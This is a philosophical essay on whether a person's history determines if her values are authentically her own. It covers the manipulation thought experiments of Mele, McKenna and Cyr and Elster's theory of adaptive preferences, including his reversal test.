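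The clause about shedding raises another difficulty. Suppose a hypnotist gives a man a love of opera that he could drop within a month if he tried. On Mele's condition he is not compelled to have it, which makes some sense, because he can choose whether to keep it. But it may never occur to him to try to drop it. If it doesn't, the love of opera will shape his evenings and friendships just as a firmly fixed one would, and he will have had as little say in it.

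### Keeping a value and acting on it

Mele distinguishes between developing an attitude autonomously, possessing it autonomously, and being autonomous regarding its influence on one's actions. Weimer accepts the distinction but argues that history determines only the first, since Alice's craving has the same origin on the day she welcomes it as on the day she renounces it.

Mele's 1995 theory does not by itself disqualify the renounced craving. Alice caused the craving by her own decision, so in Mele's sense she is not compelled to have it. Weimer concludes that Mele needs a separate condition on how people maintain their attitudes.

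One proposed condition is that a person must be able to shed the attitude. Weimer thinks this is too strict, and borrows Frankfurt's example of Martin Luther, who reportedly said of his stand against the Church that he could do no other. A devoted father may be just as unable to give up his love for his children. Neither man seems to lack self-government because of this.

Mele's 1993 condition handles both men, since neither judges it best to change. But Weimer finds it too lenient. He imagines a second addict, with exceptional willpower and access to treatment, who would succeed in giving up heroin if she judged it best. The drug keeps her from forming that judgment, because she thinks only about her next dose and cannot reason clearly about anything else. She therefore meets Mele's condition, even though she is as stuck as Alice.

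She lacks the readiness to reconsider. Richard Arneson suggested that an autonomous person stays disposed to review her life plan when disturbing evidence turns up, and that she decides how much evidence should trigger a review. Weimer agrees that she must have this disposition but denies that the threshold is hers to set. If Alice resolves to reconsider only when her husband asks her to, and then learns that the experiment is far more dangerous than she thought, she should reconsider even if he hasn't asked.

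Weimer combines Arneson's idea with Mele's to arrive at two requirements. A person must be disposed and able to review an attitude rationally if unexpected evidence shows the need, and she must be able to shed it if she then judges that best. Luther could meet both requirements while standing firm. But suppose that on the eve of his hearing he saw reliable proof that a rebellious translator had inserted the biblical passages on which he based his views. If he could not take in the proof, or could not change his mind in response, Weimer would doubt that Luther's values were still under his control.

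These requirements concern the present, but history affects how they apply. Luther may dismiss an argument for indulgences that he refuted years ago, whereas a follower who has never heard it may need to consider it. Ines will dismiss some objections because she seems to remember answering them, although she never did. If what counts as new evidence depends on her real past, then, oddly, she neglects evidence that Clara has properly dealt with. Weimer does not rely on this result. He allows that a brainwashed person might meet both requirements, and assumes that a complete theory will add a historical condition to exclude her.

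Mele describes a soldier whose wounds have left him paralysed and unable to communicate. The soldier spends part of his time considering how he ought to live, but he cannot act on his conclusions. Christman would say that the soldier has lost freedom but kept his autonomy, because autonomy requires only the ability to form intentions. Weimer replies that a person's life includes more than their psychology, and that the soldier has lost much of his control over his life.

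Mele argues that autonomy also depends on information. He imagines King George, who wants above all to serve his kingdom but learns about it only through advisers. They tell him falsehoods that lead him to enrich them. Mele denies that George rules autonomously, because without accurate information he cannot control whether his efforts succeed.

Weimer thinks that Mele confuses pursuing an end with achieving it. A fourteenth-century alchemist could turn lead into gold only by luck, if at all, but he could still choose that goal, study what was known and design his own experiments. Weimer requires only that a person have access to information from which she could build a plan that she rationally considers promising, and he counts George as able to rule autonomously. The alchemist is a good counterexample to Mele's condition. Weimer's verdict on George is harder to accept, because George's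 advisers use his beliefs to make him serve their ends, while nobody is directing the alchemist. That difference concerns the source of a person's beliefs, so history may matter to how people act on their values as well as to how they acquire them.

### Other historical conditions and what it takes to apply them

Hyun sets a broader condition than Mele, ruling out constraint as well as coercion and manipulation. He also requires an autonomous person to act on her authentic values. "Constraint" could cover a great deal, including the limited options behind the preferences that Jon Elster studied. With a condition this broad, it matters whether a value that was badly acquired can become authentic later. Vice thinks it can, and that denying this leaves people helpless before their own histories.

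In their 1998 work on moral responsibility, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that a person is responsible for an action only if the decision process behind it responds to reasons and is her own. She makes the process her own by coming to see herself, on suitable evidence, as the source of what she does and as a fair target for praise and blame. If manipulators implant this view of herself, it does not rest on evidence in the right way. Taking responsibility is also central to Frankfurt's account, but in his view it doesn't matter how a person came to take it.

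A person can meet or fail most of these conditions without anyone knowing it. Ines fails Christman's 1991 conditions even if her captors are dead and she believes her false memories. But anyone applying a condition to her must know a lot about her.

| Condition | What it requires | Who must know what |
|---|---|---|
| Dworkin, 1981 | The person identifies with her desires, and no subverting influence produced the identification. | An assessor must know what influenced her and which influences subvert reflection. She need not know. |
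| Christman, 1991 | She did not resist the desire's development, or would not have, and her reflection was uninhibited, minimally rational and free of self-deception. | An assessor must know how the desire developed and how she reacted, or would have reacted, at the time. |
| Christman, 2009 | She is competent, and undistorted reflection on the value's history would not alienate her from it. | She must know the history in the imagined test. An assessor must know both the history and how she would respond to it. |
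| Mele, 1995 | She is not compelled to have the value by bypassing that has left her unable to shed it. | An assessor must know how she acquired it, what other attitudes she has had, and whether she could shed it now. |
| Weimer, on keeping an attitude | She would review it if new evidence showed the need, and could shed it if she judged that best. | An assessor must know her present abilities and which evidence is new to her. |
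| Hyun | The value's causal history is free of coercion, manipulation and constraint. | An assessor must know the whole of that history. |
| Fischer and Ravizza, 1998 | Her process of decision responds to reasons, and she has taken responsibility for it on suitable evidence. | She must have evidence about herself as an agent. An assessor must know how she came to see herself that way. |

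## Manipulated twins, instant agents and the regress of origins

### Ann and Beth

Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Her equally talented colleague Beth values many things above philosophy. Beth has refined her reasons for these priorities over many years, and she is confident that long days in the office would ruin a rich life. Their dean wants her to be more like Ann. When ordinary persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive. They attribute it to her hierarchy of values. A team of brainwashers then installs the same hierarchy in Beth and erases every value that competes with it.

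Beth is surprised by her new zest for philosophy, and supposes that her old life had gone stale without her noticing. When she reflects on her values, she finds that they fully support a life of philosophical work, and she embraces that life wholeheartedly. Mele, who invented the case, thinks it is hard not to see her as unfree in this part of her life. Since the two women now match psychologically, he locates the difference in their histories. McKenna (2012), in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*, quotes the case in full and uses it to examine whether history matters at all. Applied to authenticity, Mele's argument has five premises:

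1. After the brainwashing, Ann and Beth match in every structural respect.
2. Ann's devotion to philosophy is her own.
3. Beth's devotion to philosophy is not her own.
4. If one woman's devotion is her own and the other's is not, some difference between them explains why.
5. The only difference that could explain it is how each woman acquired her devotion.

It follows that whether a value is a person's own depends partly on how she acquired it.

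Frankfurt rejects premise 3, because Beth is wholehearted about her new life. A thoroughgoing sceptic rejects premise 2, arguing that Ann did not choose her initial values either. One might also attack premise 1, since Beth remembers another way of life and Ann does not. But the brainwashers could alter Beth's memories too, as Ines's captors altered hers. Marina Oshana, who ties autonomy to a person's power over her circumstances, could reject premise 5 if the women's circumstances differed, but they don't, since both women work for the same dean.

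In Mele's version, neither woman can do anything but work. McKenna stipulates that both could still go home early, although neither could give up her values at will. He thinks most people's deepest values are like this. He cannot stop caring about his wife's welfare at will, for example, but people can usually act against such values. The change also helps with the question of authenticity, because a compulsion can no longer explain the judgment about Beth.

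Most philosophers who discuss Beth ask whether she is morally responsible for what she does. They mean direct responsibility, which does not derive wholly from responsibility for something earlier. A drunk driver's responsibility for a crash, by contrast, may derive wholly from her responsibility for deciding to drink. Responsibility and authenticity do not always go together. Ishtiyaque Haji, for instance, treats authenticity as a requirement for responsibility in addition to acting freely, so on his view a person might act freely from a value that is not her own. For simplicity, McKenna does not distinguish responsibility from authenticity.

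### Could Beth's new values be her own?

McKenna defends the non-historical view without adopting it. He grants that Ann is responsible for more than Beth, because Ann freely made herself into a devoted philosopher. He thinks people may sense this difference and wrongly conclude that Beth is not responsible for the work she does now. This is a fair point about responsibility, but it gives less support to the non-historical view of authenticity. A historicist thinks that helping to form a value is part of what makes it one's own. Someone who grants that Ann helped form her values and Beth did not still needs a reason to think this is irrelevant to whether those values are their own.

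As Nomy Arpaly points out, the dean wronged Beth by robbing her of a character she had fashioned for herself. McKenna suggests, much as Talbert does, that we can acknowledge this wrong and still hold Beth responsible for what she does now. This adds little to Talbert's diagnosis on the question of authenticity, because the dean may still have wronged Beth by giving her a value that was not her own.

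McKenna also asks readers to imagine dealing with Beth after the change. She can reason and choose otherwise as well as Ann can, so if she insulted your child or cheated you out of money, resentment might well seem fitting. As with Talbert's account of blame, whether resentment is fitting does not settle whether her values are her own.

Mele describes a variant in which the brainwashers restore the victim's old self immediately after she acts. Hardly anyone would want to blame the restored woman. McKenna compares blaming her to blaming someone who has just dropped dead, which is pointless even if the person deserved it. Manuel Vargas accepts the harsher conclusion. Cyr reports in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility* that Vargas considers a Beth who has evil values for a single day and judges her responsible for the evil she does that day.

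The reversal is more awkward for a non-historical account of authenticity. It is natural to say that the brainwashers have given Beth *her* values back, which suggests that the ones she had in the meantime were less her own. Someone who thinks authenticity depends only on present attitudes must say that she lost one set of values that were fully hers, acquired another set that were also fully hers, and then lost those too. This position is consistent, but McKenna's point about blame does not make it more believable. McKenna calls Beth's case powerful and claims only that it does not refute the non-historical view.

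### A woman with no past

McKenna argues for that view mainly with a case of his own, in which a god instantly creates a thirty-year-old woman, Suzie Instant. She is psychologically healthy and has a full set of false memories. She has values she cannot shed at will, and she is proud of the years of effort she believes she spent acquiring them. She is sensitive to reasons and good at resisting temptation. Soon after her creation she acts on one of her values, although she could have done otherwise. McKenna finds it hard to see why her action should not count as free.

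The same god makes another woman, Suzie Normal, as a zygote and leaves her to grow up in the usual way. At thirty she matches Suzie Instant exactly and makes the same choice. McKenna thinks it would be arbitrary to call only Suzie Normal free when the main difference is that her history took thirty years and Suzie Instant's took a moment. A historicist can answer that the years matter because of what Suzie Normal did in them, such as trying things out and changing her mind. Still, it would be odd to call Suzie Instant's values foreign to her, since she never had any others and nobody else has a better claim to them.

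If Suzie Instant can own her values, then no positive historical condition is correct, because such a condition requires a person to have gone through a certain process and she has gone through none. Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that a person take responsibility on suitable evidence is a positive condition. A negative condition such as Mele's is compatible with her owning her values. Beth fails it because of what the brainwashers did to her, but Suzie Instant meets it, since nothing of that kind has happened to her. She had no capacities for the god to bypass until he created her.

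This is why Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, proposes only a negative condition. His own instant agent, Athena, comes into existence by magic with her beliefs and values in place, and she can drop any of her attitudes at will. He argues that if Athena is possible, she may possess her values autonomously from her first moment. He doesn't claim that she is possible. According to Donald Davidson's theory of mental content, a being who appeared in this way would at first have no thoughts.

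Mele also describes "minutelings", which avoid Davidson's objection. Technicians grow an unconscious human body for years, then give it a copy of a real person's psychology. The resulting conscious being lives for no more than a minute. Mele is agnostic about whether a minuteling is responsible for its first decision. He needs only the possibility that it is, because a negative condition will be correct either way, whereas a positive one might not be.

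McKenna doubts that the negative condition can stand on its own. He distinguishes two ways of wording it:

- The person has a history, and it does not include the acquisition of unsheddable values by bypassing.
- The person does not have a history that includes the acquisition of unsheddable values by bypassing.

Suzie Instant meets only the second wording. Hyun's definition of authentic values describes their causal history and reads more naturally in the first wording. McKenna argues that nobody would have a motive for accepting the second wording unless the first were already attractive, so he looks for what makes the first attractive.

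He finds it by imagining another philosopher, Ann*, the child of two obsessive professors. She absorbed their values without effort and never seriously questioned them. Brainwashing would not rob her of a character she had worked to build, since she did no such work. It would still be objectionable, and McKenna suggests this is because it would take away her *opportunity* to shape her own values. But having had that opportunity is a positive requirement. Suzie Instant never had it, so if this is the reason for excluding Beth, it excludes Suzie Instant too.

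### Losing values and never having had any

McKenna's argument works only if the best account of what brainwashing takes away is the opportunity to shape one's values. Another possible account is that Beth lost the values she already had, whereas Suzie Instant had none to lose. Some variations on Beth's case help to show how much of the intuition this loss explains.

Suppose a fever makes Beth stop caring about everything she valued more than philosophy, and nobody implants new values in her. Over the following year she spends more time on her work and comes to love it. She has suffered a misfortune, but her new devotion seems to be her own. So erasing a person's values does not by itself make the values she develops afterward inauthentic.

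Suppose instead that the brainwashers erase none of Beth's values but add a devotion to philosophy strong enough to prevail whenever it conflicts with her friendships or other interests. This devotion seems hardly more her own than the one in Mele's version. The problem seems to be that someone overrode her existing values with one that neither grew out of them nor was constrained by them. Erasing the old values is the most thorough way to override them.

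In another version, the fever first leaves Beth with no view about how to spend her days, and the dean's team then instills the devotion. Intuitions about this case are much less firm. Anyone who still thinks the devotion is not hers should worry that the same is true of Suzie Instant's values, since her god also instilled them where there were none. But if the devotion might be hers, there is reason to believe that the intuition about the original case depended mostly on the displacement of Beth's existing values.

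Mele's own principle gives displacement a large role. According to Mele, a person is not responsible for an action if four things are true:

1. His long-standing values ruled out even a desire to act in that way.
2. He was responsible for having those values.
3. Recent manipulation, to which he did not consent, suddenly and radically transformed them, making the action attractive.
4. Either the only values that enable him to do otherwise are also implanted ones, unlike any he lost, or his new values leave him unable to do otherwise, in the sense in which Luther could not.

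Mele treats these conditions as sufficient but not necessary for a manipulated person to lack responsibility. He describes Mike, a little rascal whose values manipulators replace overnight with those of a kind child. Mike was never responsible for his rascally values, but Mele is still strongly disinclined to call him responsible for the kind act he performs the next morning, because the implanted values are very different from the erased ones and because Mike would have had no chance of acting kindly without the manipulation. Both reasons concern the relation between the new values and the old.

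The values that survive the brainwashing also matter. In a longer version of Beth's story, which Cyr recounts, the brainwashers leave whatever she values most intact. After a year of hard philosophical work, she embraces the implanted values as part of a life that supports what she values most. Mele thinks she can then be responsible for acting on them. This makes sense if the original fault was that the implanted values displaced Beth's own, because she has since accepted them on the basis of values that are her own.

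Displacement also explains the case of Ann*. She made no effort to form her values, but she lived by them, and a brainwasher would replace them with values somebody else chose. This explanation doesn't require a person to have had an opportunity to shape herself. So McKenna is wrong to think that a negative condition must derive its appeal from a positive one.

However, a condition based on displacement is seriously limited because it does not rule out values that somebody else designed from the beginning. Robert Kane's example is *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a community whose members can do whatever they want, because its founder has had them conditioned since childhood to want only what they can have. The members are thoroughly satisfied with themselves. Kane says their wills are not their own, but conditioning that starts early enough displaces very few existing values.

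McKenna's alternative can cover such cases. In 2012 he wrote that it was "extremely appealing" to require that a person had the opportunity to shape her evaluative standpoint using her own abilities, and that she acquired none of her unsheddable values by bypassing. He had defended the non-historical view but later developed a modest historical theory along these lines. It is modest because a person need not have taken the opportunity. Ann* meets the requirement, but people raised in Walden Two may not.

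McKenna acknowledges that the requirement may exclude too many people, since it is unclear how many of us have had a real chance to assess the values we act on. He adds, following Vargas, that people who try to form their characters often cannot foresee the results. Lacking the chance to assess one's values matters for both blame and authenticity, but the unpredictability matters more for blame, because Clara's love of silence can be her own even if she never expected to acquire it.

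Haji tries to keep the natural verdicts on both Beth and Suzie Instant. On his hybrid view, a person doesn't need a past to be responsible, but if she has one, it must be of a certain sort. Mele points out that this is still a historicist view, because a person's past can keep her from being responsible.

### Ownership by degrees

All of these positions treat Beth's case as a yes-or-no question, which Cyr thinks is their mistake. On his view, which he calls history-sensitive structuralism, the present structure of a person's mind determines whether she is responsible for an action at all, and her history affects how responsible she is.

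The link between the two is constitutive luck, or luck in being the kind of person one is. Control comes in degrees, and the more something is a matter of luck for a person, the less she controls it. Beth had spent years refining her old values, so they were no longer wholly a matter of luck for her, whereas the values she acquired through brainwashing are. Cyr concludes that Beth is responsible for staying late to review a manuscript, but less responsible than Ann is for doing the same.

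Cyr thinks standard structuralists get this wrong. Besides Vargas, he discusses David Brink, who imagines a woman called Fig with paranoid delusions about Professor Plum. Manipulation makes her able to respond to reasons, and she kills him while in that condition. Brink holds that she has no more excuse than a killer who could respond to reasons without manipulation. Cyr finds it highly counterintuitive that such people are *fully* responsible. Craig Agule instead explains the intuition as a conflict between blame and sympathy, both of which are fitting. Cyr accepts that this conflict exists but thinks responsibility is also reduced.

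Treating responsibility as a matter of degree also helps with less dramatic influences. In one of Mele's cases, Carl has sworn off snacks but gives in to a craving about one day in ten. A prankster flashes a hidden message that gives him a craving of the usual strength, and he eats. Mele thinks that Carl is plausibly responsible, and Cyr agrees. But one could strengthen the influence step by step until Carl's case resembled Beth's. Cyr objects that nothing Mele has said rules out responsibility vanishing suddenly at some step. Mele could answer that it decreases gradually. This would require little change to his view, since he already allows that someone with no responsibility for any part of his present condition may lack "full-blown" responsibility for what he does.

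Applied to authenticity, Cyr's proposal implies that Beth's devotion is her own from the start, though less so than Ann's, and becomes more fully hers as she reflects on it. Two people with identical minds can therefore own their values to different degrees. So history can affect how authentic a person's values are, but on Cyr's structuralism it cannot make them entirely inauthentic.

Beth's recovery is the weak point in Cyr's account. Like Ines, she reflects by standards that her manipulators installed, so her approval doesn't show that she is gaining control. Cyr can reply that children also first reflect by standards other people gave them. That is true, so his account of how Beth recovers depends on an account of how anyone first gains control.

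### Nobody chooses her first values

Suppose a value is a person's own only if she chose it on the basis of values that were already her own. Clara chose the religious life because she valued prayer. For that choice to make the value her own, she must already have chosen to value prayer on the basis of some earlier value, which she must have chosen in the same way. Clara cannot have made infinitely many choices in a finite life, so she must have had some value that she did not choose on the basis of any other. By the proposed standard, that value was not her own, and neither were the values she later chose on the basis of it. Galen Strawson uses a regress of this kind to argue that nobody is ultimately responsible for the way she is.

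The usual response is to reject the standard. Reath thinks a capacity to assess one's values critically is enough. This stops the regress, but Beth has that capacity too. Someone who wants to deny that her values are authentic needs a reply to the regress that doesn't imply that they are.

Noggle (2005), in *Autonomy and the Paradox of Self-Creation*, compares losing autonomy to losing political control. A state can fall to a foreign conqueror or to a usurper from within. Likewise, a person can lose control to outside coercion or to forces inside her head, such as an addiction, a phobia or a desire that a hypnotist implanted. These inner forces seem alien because they do not come from her goals, values and beliefs.

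The comparison suggests a way to stop the regress, since a usurper must overthrow someone. A child's first values replace no earlier values of hers, so they need no authorisation, and later values can arise from them. Beth's new values did replace earlier ones, but she does not experience them as alien, because her present goals and beliefs all support them. Calling them usurpers therefore requires looking at the moment they replaced her old values, and so at her history.

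A related puzzle arises when a person's values change later in life. If her new values are continuous with her old ones, she is only working out what she already was. If they are not, she does not bring the change about. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, adapts this paradox from Strawson and answers that one value can depend on another teleologically, as a step depends on the end it is for. The point of Clara's first trial stay could then come partly from the love of silence she hoped to acquire, and not only from what she already valued. This explains how an adult can deliberately change her values, but it cannot explain an infant's first values, because an infant is not yet aiming to become anyone.

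As Cyr reports, Marcela Herdova (2020) argues that major changes in character are transformative experiences, and that a person cannot rationally and intentionally gain new values for the reasons that would justify gaining them. She infers that if manipulation undermines responsibility, so do ordinary transformative experiences. Cyr accepts the parallel. He thinks a despicable man who becomes good through a sudden conversion deserves some credit for his next good deed, but much less than someone who had cultivated a good character. A historicist about authenticity may be able to resist the parallel, because a conversion can draw on the convert's own doubts and longings, while brainwashing need not.

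Cyr uses the regress to argue against historicism. If anyone is ever responsible, some people must be responsible while their characters are still entirely a matter of luck. Young children are in this position when they first become responsible. Cyr sees no relevant difference between such a child and Beth, so if the child can be responsible, Beth can be too.

Mele argues that even before a child is responsible for anything, he has some control over his values, because he learns from the consequences of what he does and changes his behaviour. Cyr responds with an example of two boys, Tony and Anton, who have the same capacities and values. Tony's values developed normally, while manipulators have just given Anton his. Neither boy is responsible for his values, so Cyr thinks both are responsible for acting on them.

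Even if a child's early learning is too slight to make him blameworthy, it can make a value more authentically his own. If Tony has found out for himself that sharing toys brings friends, his liking for sharing fits his experience in a way that Anton's does not. Cyr's argument from the child's case to Beth's is therefore weaker for authenticity than for responsibility. It would still work for a child's very first likings, since all this learning had to start from them.

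### The designed zygote

Another of Mele's cases challenges historicists who appeal to normal development. The goddess Diana creates a zygote so that the man who grows from it, Ernie, will one day perform an act she intends. She then leaves him alone to lead a normal human life. His world is deterministic, meaning that its state at any time allows only one future, so Diana has settled Ernie's values as firmly as the brainwashers settled Beth's. But in a deterministic world, ordinary genes and parents settle everyone else's values just as firmly, though nobody intends the result. If brainwashing makes Beth's values inauthentic, then Ernie's seem inauthentic too, and so do everyone else's.

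Compatibilists hold that people can be free and responsible in a deterministic world. McKenna and Mele agree that compatibilists must count Ernie as responsible for the act Diana had in mind. A similar argument supports calling his values authentic. He acquired them through his own abilities, and nobody bypassed those abilities or displaced anything he already valued. If chance had assembled the same zygote in the same world, he would have had the same experiences throughout his life. Diana's intention is relevant to what she did, but it is hard to see how it could affect whether the values are his.

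A historicist who accepts this can distinguish Ernie from Beth, but he cannot explain why Beth's values are not her own by saying that someone else decided what they would be, since that is also true of Ernie. Kane would keep that explanation and deny that either of them is self-governing, because he thinks people must be the original creators of their own ends. But the regress makes that demand very hard to meet.

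Parents fall somewhere between Diana and the dean. They often intend their children to have certain values, and unlike Diana they stay involved while those values form. If intention is not what matters, a mother does not make her daughter's faith inauthentic just by hoping to raise a devout child and succeeding. It matters more whether she answers the girl's questions or makes her afraid to ask them.

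## Adaptive preferences and Elster's test for them

### The fox and the grapes

A want can have a troubling origin even if nobody set out to influence the person who has it. In the fable, a hungry fox cannot reach some grapes, decides they are sour and walks away. The social theorist Jon Elster (1982), in *Sour Grapes*, uses the fable against utilitarianism, here the view that social choices should satisfy people's wants as far as possible. If someone fenced off the grapes, a utilitarian would count no loss of welfare, because the fox doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he was convinced he would never get them, so his preferences can hardly justify the fence.

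Elster calls wants shaped by a lack of options adaptive preferences, and he asks why satisfying them should guide social choice. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), a post on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, explains that such cases direct attention to the past because, if a preference is genuine and its content is not troubling, the fault must lie in its history. The post adds that outside influence alone cannot be the fault.

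### Five processes that resemble adaptation

Learning also changes what people want. Suppose a farm labourer prefers the country, where he is his own master, to better-paid work in the city. He moves anyway and comes to prefer the city. He may have learned what city life is like, or he may just have got used to it. Elster distinguishes the two by asking what would happen if the labourer moved back. A preference based on learning would last, but a merely adaptive one would reverse. This test is imperfect, since an addiction can also outlast the circumstances that produced it.

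Utilitarians can allow for learning by giving more weight to the preferences of people who have tried both town and country life. Elster thinks even this has a drawback, because people raised alternately in each would be better informed but have less character. But if people simply prefer wherever they happen to live, their preferences give a government no reason to move them or to leave them where they are.

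In precommitment, a person restricts her own options because of what she already wants. In adaptation, by contrast, she wants something because her options are restricted. Clara's vow to stay in the community for life would be an example of precommitment. But twenty years later, she may want to stay partly because she can no longer leave. Elster sees the same risk in marriage, and says that some couples stay unmarried to be certain that their love is not a product of adaptation.

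Adaptation also differs from manipulation by other people. Steven Lukes suggested that the supreme exercise of power is to give others the desires one wants them to have. Elster, drawing on the historian Paul Veyne, replies that oppressed people resign themselves because constant frustration would be unbearable. Their contentment benefits their rulers, but that benefit doesn't explain it. He adds that rulers can instil such attitudes only if they aren't trying to. That is hard to believe of all propaganda and schooling, but adaptation and manipulation would still differ if he were wrong about this.

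Adaptive preferences are harder to distinguish from the results of character planning, the deliberate reshaping of one's own wants. A Stoic who understands why he is frustrated may train himself to want what he can have. He acts on a second-order desire, whereas discomfort changes the fox's wants without the fox intending it. Elster thinks the results tend to differ too. Adaptation often leaves people meeker than their situation requires. It also usually lowers their opinion of what they cannot have, while character planning aims to raise their opinion of what they can have.

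Suppose a man rates his marriage at 5 and the marriages he might have had at 9. He can end his frustration by dwelling on the faults of the women who rejected him until the 9 falls to 5, or by learning to appreciate his wife until the 5 rises to 9. The second way leaves him better off. Adaptation tends to work in the first way and character planning in the second, but Elster concedes that in general we can tell them apart only by looking at the process that actually formed the want.

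Bovens (1992), in *Sour Grapes and Character Planning*, proposes instead that character planning and sour grapes differ in their results, because only character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences. The fox, for instance, may still think that ripe grapes are worth having and have changed his mind only about the bunch he can't reach. A character planner could revise his reasons too, perhaps by coming to care less about sweet food. If Bovens is right, a non-historical condition can distinguish the two. But thorough resignation might also change the fox's reasons, and his preferences would then be as coherent as those of the hypnotist's victim.

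Wishful thinking distorts how a person sees her situation, whereas adaptation changes how she evaluates it. A man who misses a promotion is thinking wishfully if he falsely believes that his superiors fear his ability, but he is adapting his preferences if he decides that the top job isn't worth having. The fox in the sour grapes fable is an awkward example of adaptation, because in the French version he wrongly believes that the grapes are unripe.

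Elster illustrates this last contrast with *The American Soldier*, a study of US servicemen that found more frustration about promotion in the branches where promotion was more common. Frequent promotions may have given the men unrealistic hopes, or may have freed them from adaptation, so that they began to want a promotion they had previously given up on. A utilitarian can dismiss frustration caused by irrational beliefs, but has no similar reason to dismiss frustration caused by greater ambition.

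### Signs of adaptation

If adaptation differs from character planning only in how the want was formed, an assessor needs to know how it was formed. Elster says that direct evidence of this is "usually unavailable". He also admits that he has no general criterion for autonomous wants. He can list many ways in which wants go wrong, but he is not confident that a want is autonomous just because it arose in none of those ways. This makes him more cautious than Mele, whose negative condition is supposed to be the only historical condition a theory needs.

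Elster looks for indirect evidence instead. He says that if a person wants to do something and knows she is free not to do it, necessity cannot have shaped her want. But necessity may have shaped it before she became free. A man who came to like solitude in prison may still prefer it ten years after his release, when he is free to seek company. Elster could say that a preference this durable is not adaptive, since he treats adaptation as reversible. His definition would then leave out some of the most lasting effects of having no options.

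Another sign is whether people want things they can't have. If a person's favourite option is always one open to her, her wants may have followed her options. This is less likely if she also wants many things she can't have. But a successful character planner's favourite option will also be one open to him, so this sign cannot distinguish him from the fox. Elster therefore tentatively proposes another test.

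### The reversal test

Let S₁ and S₂ be two sets of available options. Let R₁ be the way a person ranks all the options, including those she cannot have, when S₁ is available, and let R₂ be the way she ranks them when S₂ is available. Write *x* P₁ *y* if she strictly prefers *x* to *y* in R₁, and similarly for P₂. Her preferences pass the test only if there is no pair of options for which

*x* P₁ *y* and *y* P₂ *x*.

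Elster allows a strict preference to weaken to indifference, and indifference to turn into a preference, because people don't need to make fine distinctions among options they cannot have, but may need to make them among options that have just opened up. They have no such reason to reverse a ranking. If the fox preferred raspberries to strawberries before he gave up on the grapes, he shouldn't prefer strawberries to raspberries afterwards.

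In Elster's example, a free man ranks being a free civilian first, being a prisoner in a concentration camp second and being a guard there last. Once he is in the camp, he can be only a prisoner or a guard, and he may come to rank being a guard first, a free civilian second and a prisoner last. A Stoic in the same camp might instead become indifferent between being a prisoner and being free, while still ranking being a guard last.

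| Pair | Preference while free | Adapted prisoner's preference | Stoic prisoner's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian or prisoner | Civilian | Civilian | Indifferent |
| Civilian or guard | Civilian | Guard | Civilian |
| Prisoner or guard | Prisoner | Guard | Prisoner |

The adapted prisoner fails the test because he has reversed two strict preferences, while the Stoic passes because he has only gone from preference to indifference. Checking only whether each man prefers something he can't have would not distinguish them, since each can have his first choice or an option tied for first.

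The test can also produce false positives. In Elster's example, the labourer who moves to the city comes to prefer mechanised farming, which he used to rank last. Elster counts this as a failure. But suppose the labourer has worked in a machine shop and learned that machines would spare his back and leave his evenings free. He then has good reasons for his new ranking, even though it reversed the old one after his options changed. Elster himself thinks social choice should take account of preferences that people acquire by learning. To rule out learning, an assessor would also have to find out whether the labourer would change his mind again if he moved back.

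The test misses other cases. Suppose Lena would rather go to university than work in the family shop, and then her country closes its universities to women. Over the next year, without noticing, she stops caring which of the two she does. Her strict preference has become indifference, so she passes the test, although she adapted as unwittingly as the fox. A woman who had deliberately trained herself to stop caring would have the same rankings before and after, so the test cannot distinguish her from Lena. There are also no two rankings to compare if a person has never known of other options, as with Vice's contented wife.

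Even when there are two rankings to compare, people may be unable to rank lives they have never had the chance to live. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, accepts that a shopper can rank goods she cannot afford, but doubts that people can rank every logically possible situation. A free civilian may say that he would rather be a prisoner than a guard with little idea of what either is like. If he changes his mind in the camp, it may be partly because he has learned what they are like.

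The test also compares a person's rankings instead of tracing how her want arose. It is non-historical if these are the rankings she would have under different sets of options. If they are the rankings she actually had at different times, the test uses information about her past, but not about what caused her to change. Elster recognises this limit, saying that records of past preferences might reveal people whose wants vary with their options, but that the correlation would be crude. He concludes that "ethics needs history" because adaptation may leave no trace in a person's present preferences.

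### Was the Industrial Revolution a good thing?

Elster uses these ideas to ask whether industrialisation in Britain was a good thing. He compares three societies: *x* is Britain before industrialisation, *y* is the industrial Britain that emerged, and *z* is an industrial Britain in which more people enjoy the benefits. He assumes that people's wants changed between *x* and *y*. The invented figures below satisfy his assumptions and show the total satisfaction in each society, judged first by the wants people had before industrialisation and then by the wants they had after it.

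| Society | Judged by pre-industrial wants | Judged by industrial wants |
|---|---|---|
| *x*, before industrialisation | 10 | 2 |
| *y*, industrial Britain as it was | 7 | 6 |
| *z*, a fairer industrial Britain | 8 | 9 |

Before industrialisation, people live in the society they like best, and their total satisfaction is 10. Afterwards it is 6, because they now want *z* and do not have it. But they wouldn't go back, because with their new wants, the old life would give them a satisfaction of only 2. Similarly, people often say that they were happier without a new possession but would now be miserable if they lost it.

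Ordinal utilitarians use only the order in which people rank options. The pre-industrial ranking places *x* above *y*, and the industrial ranking reverses that order. Because ordinal utilitarians have no other information, they cannot choose between the rankings or recommend either society. Elster objects to this because he thinks a theory of social choice should guide action.

Cardinal utilitarians also measure how satisfied people are, and can compare totals across people and times. If satisfaction fell from 10 before industrialisation to 6 after it, they must conclude that industrialisation was a mistake. Elster rejects this conclusion because he thinks that industrialisation freed people from adaptive preferences, and that a small loss of welfare can be worth accepting for a large gain in autonomy. He cites Friedrich Engels, who thought that the old way of life, however cosy, was "not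 worthy of human beings". Elster adds that if satisfaction were all that mattered, handing out enough tranquillisers would solve social problems.

The argument shows that we cannot tell from a total of satisfaction whether people are content because they have what they want or because they have stopped wanting more. To conclude that cardinal utilitarianism gives the wrong answer, we must also agree that the workers' new wants were more autonomous and that this was worth some unhappiness. A follower of Mill, who counts autonomy as part of well-being, can say that the figure of 10 overstates how well off people were before industrialisation. He can then agree with Elster that industrialisation was worthwhile, but only by giving up the idea that satisfying wants is all that matters.

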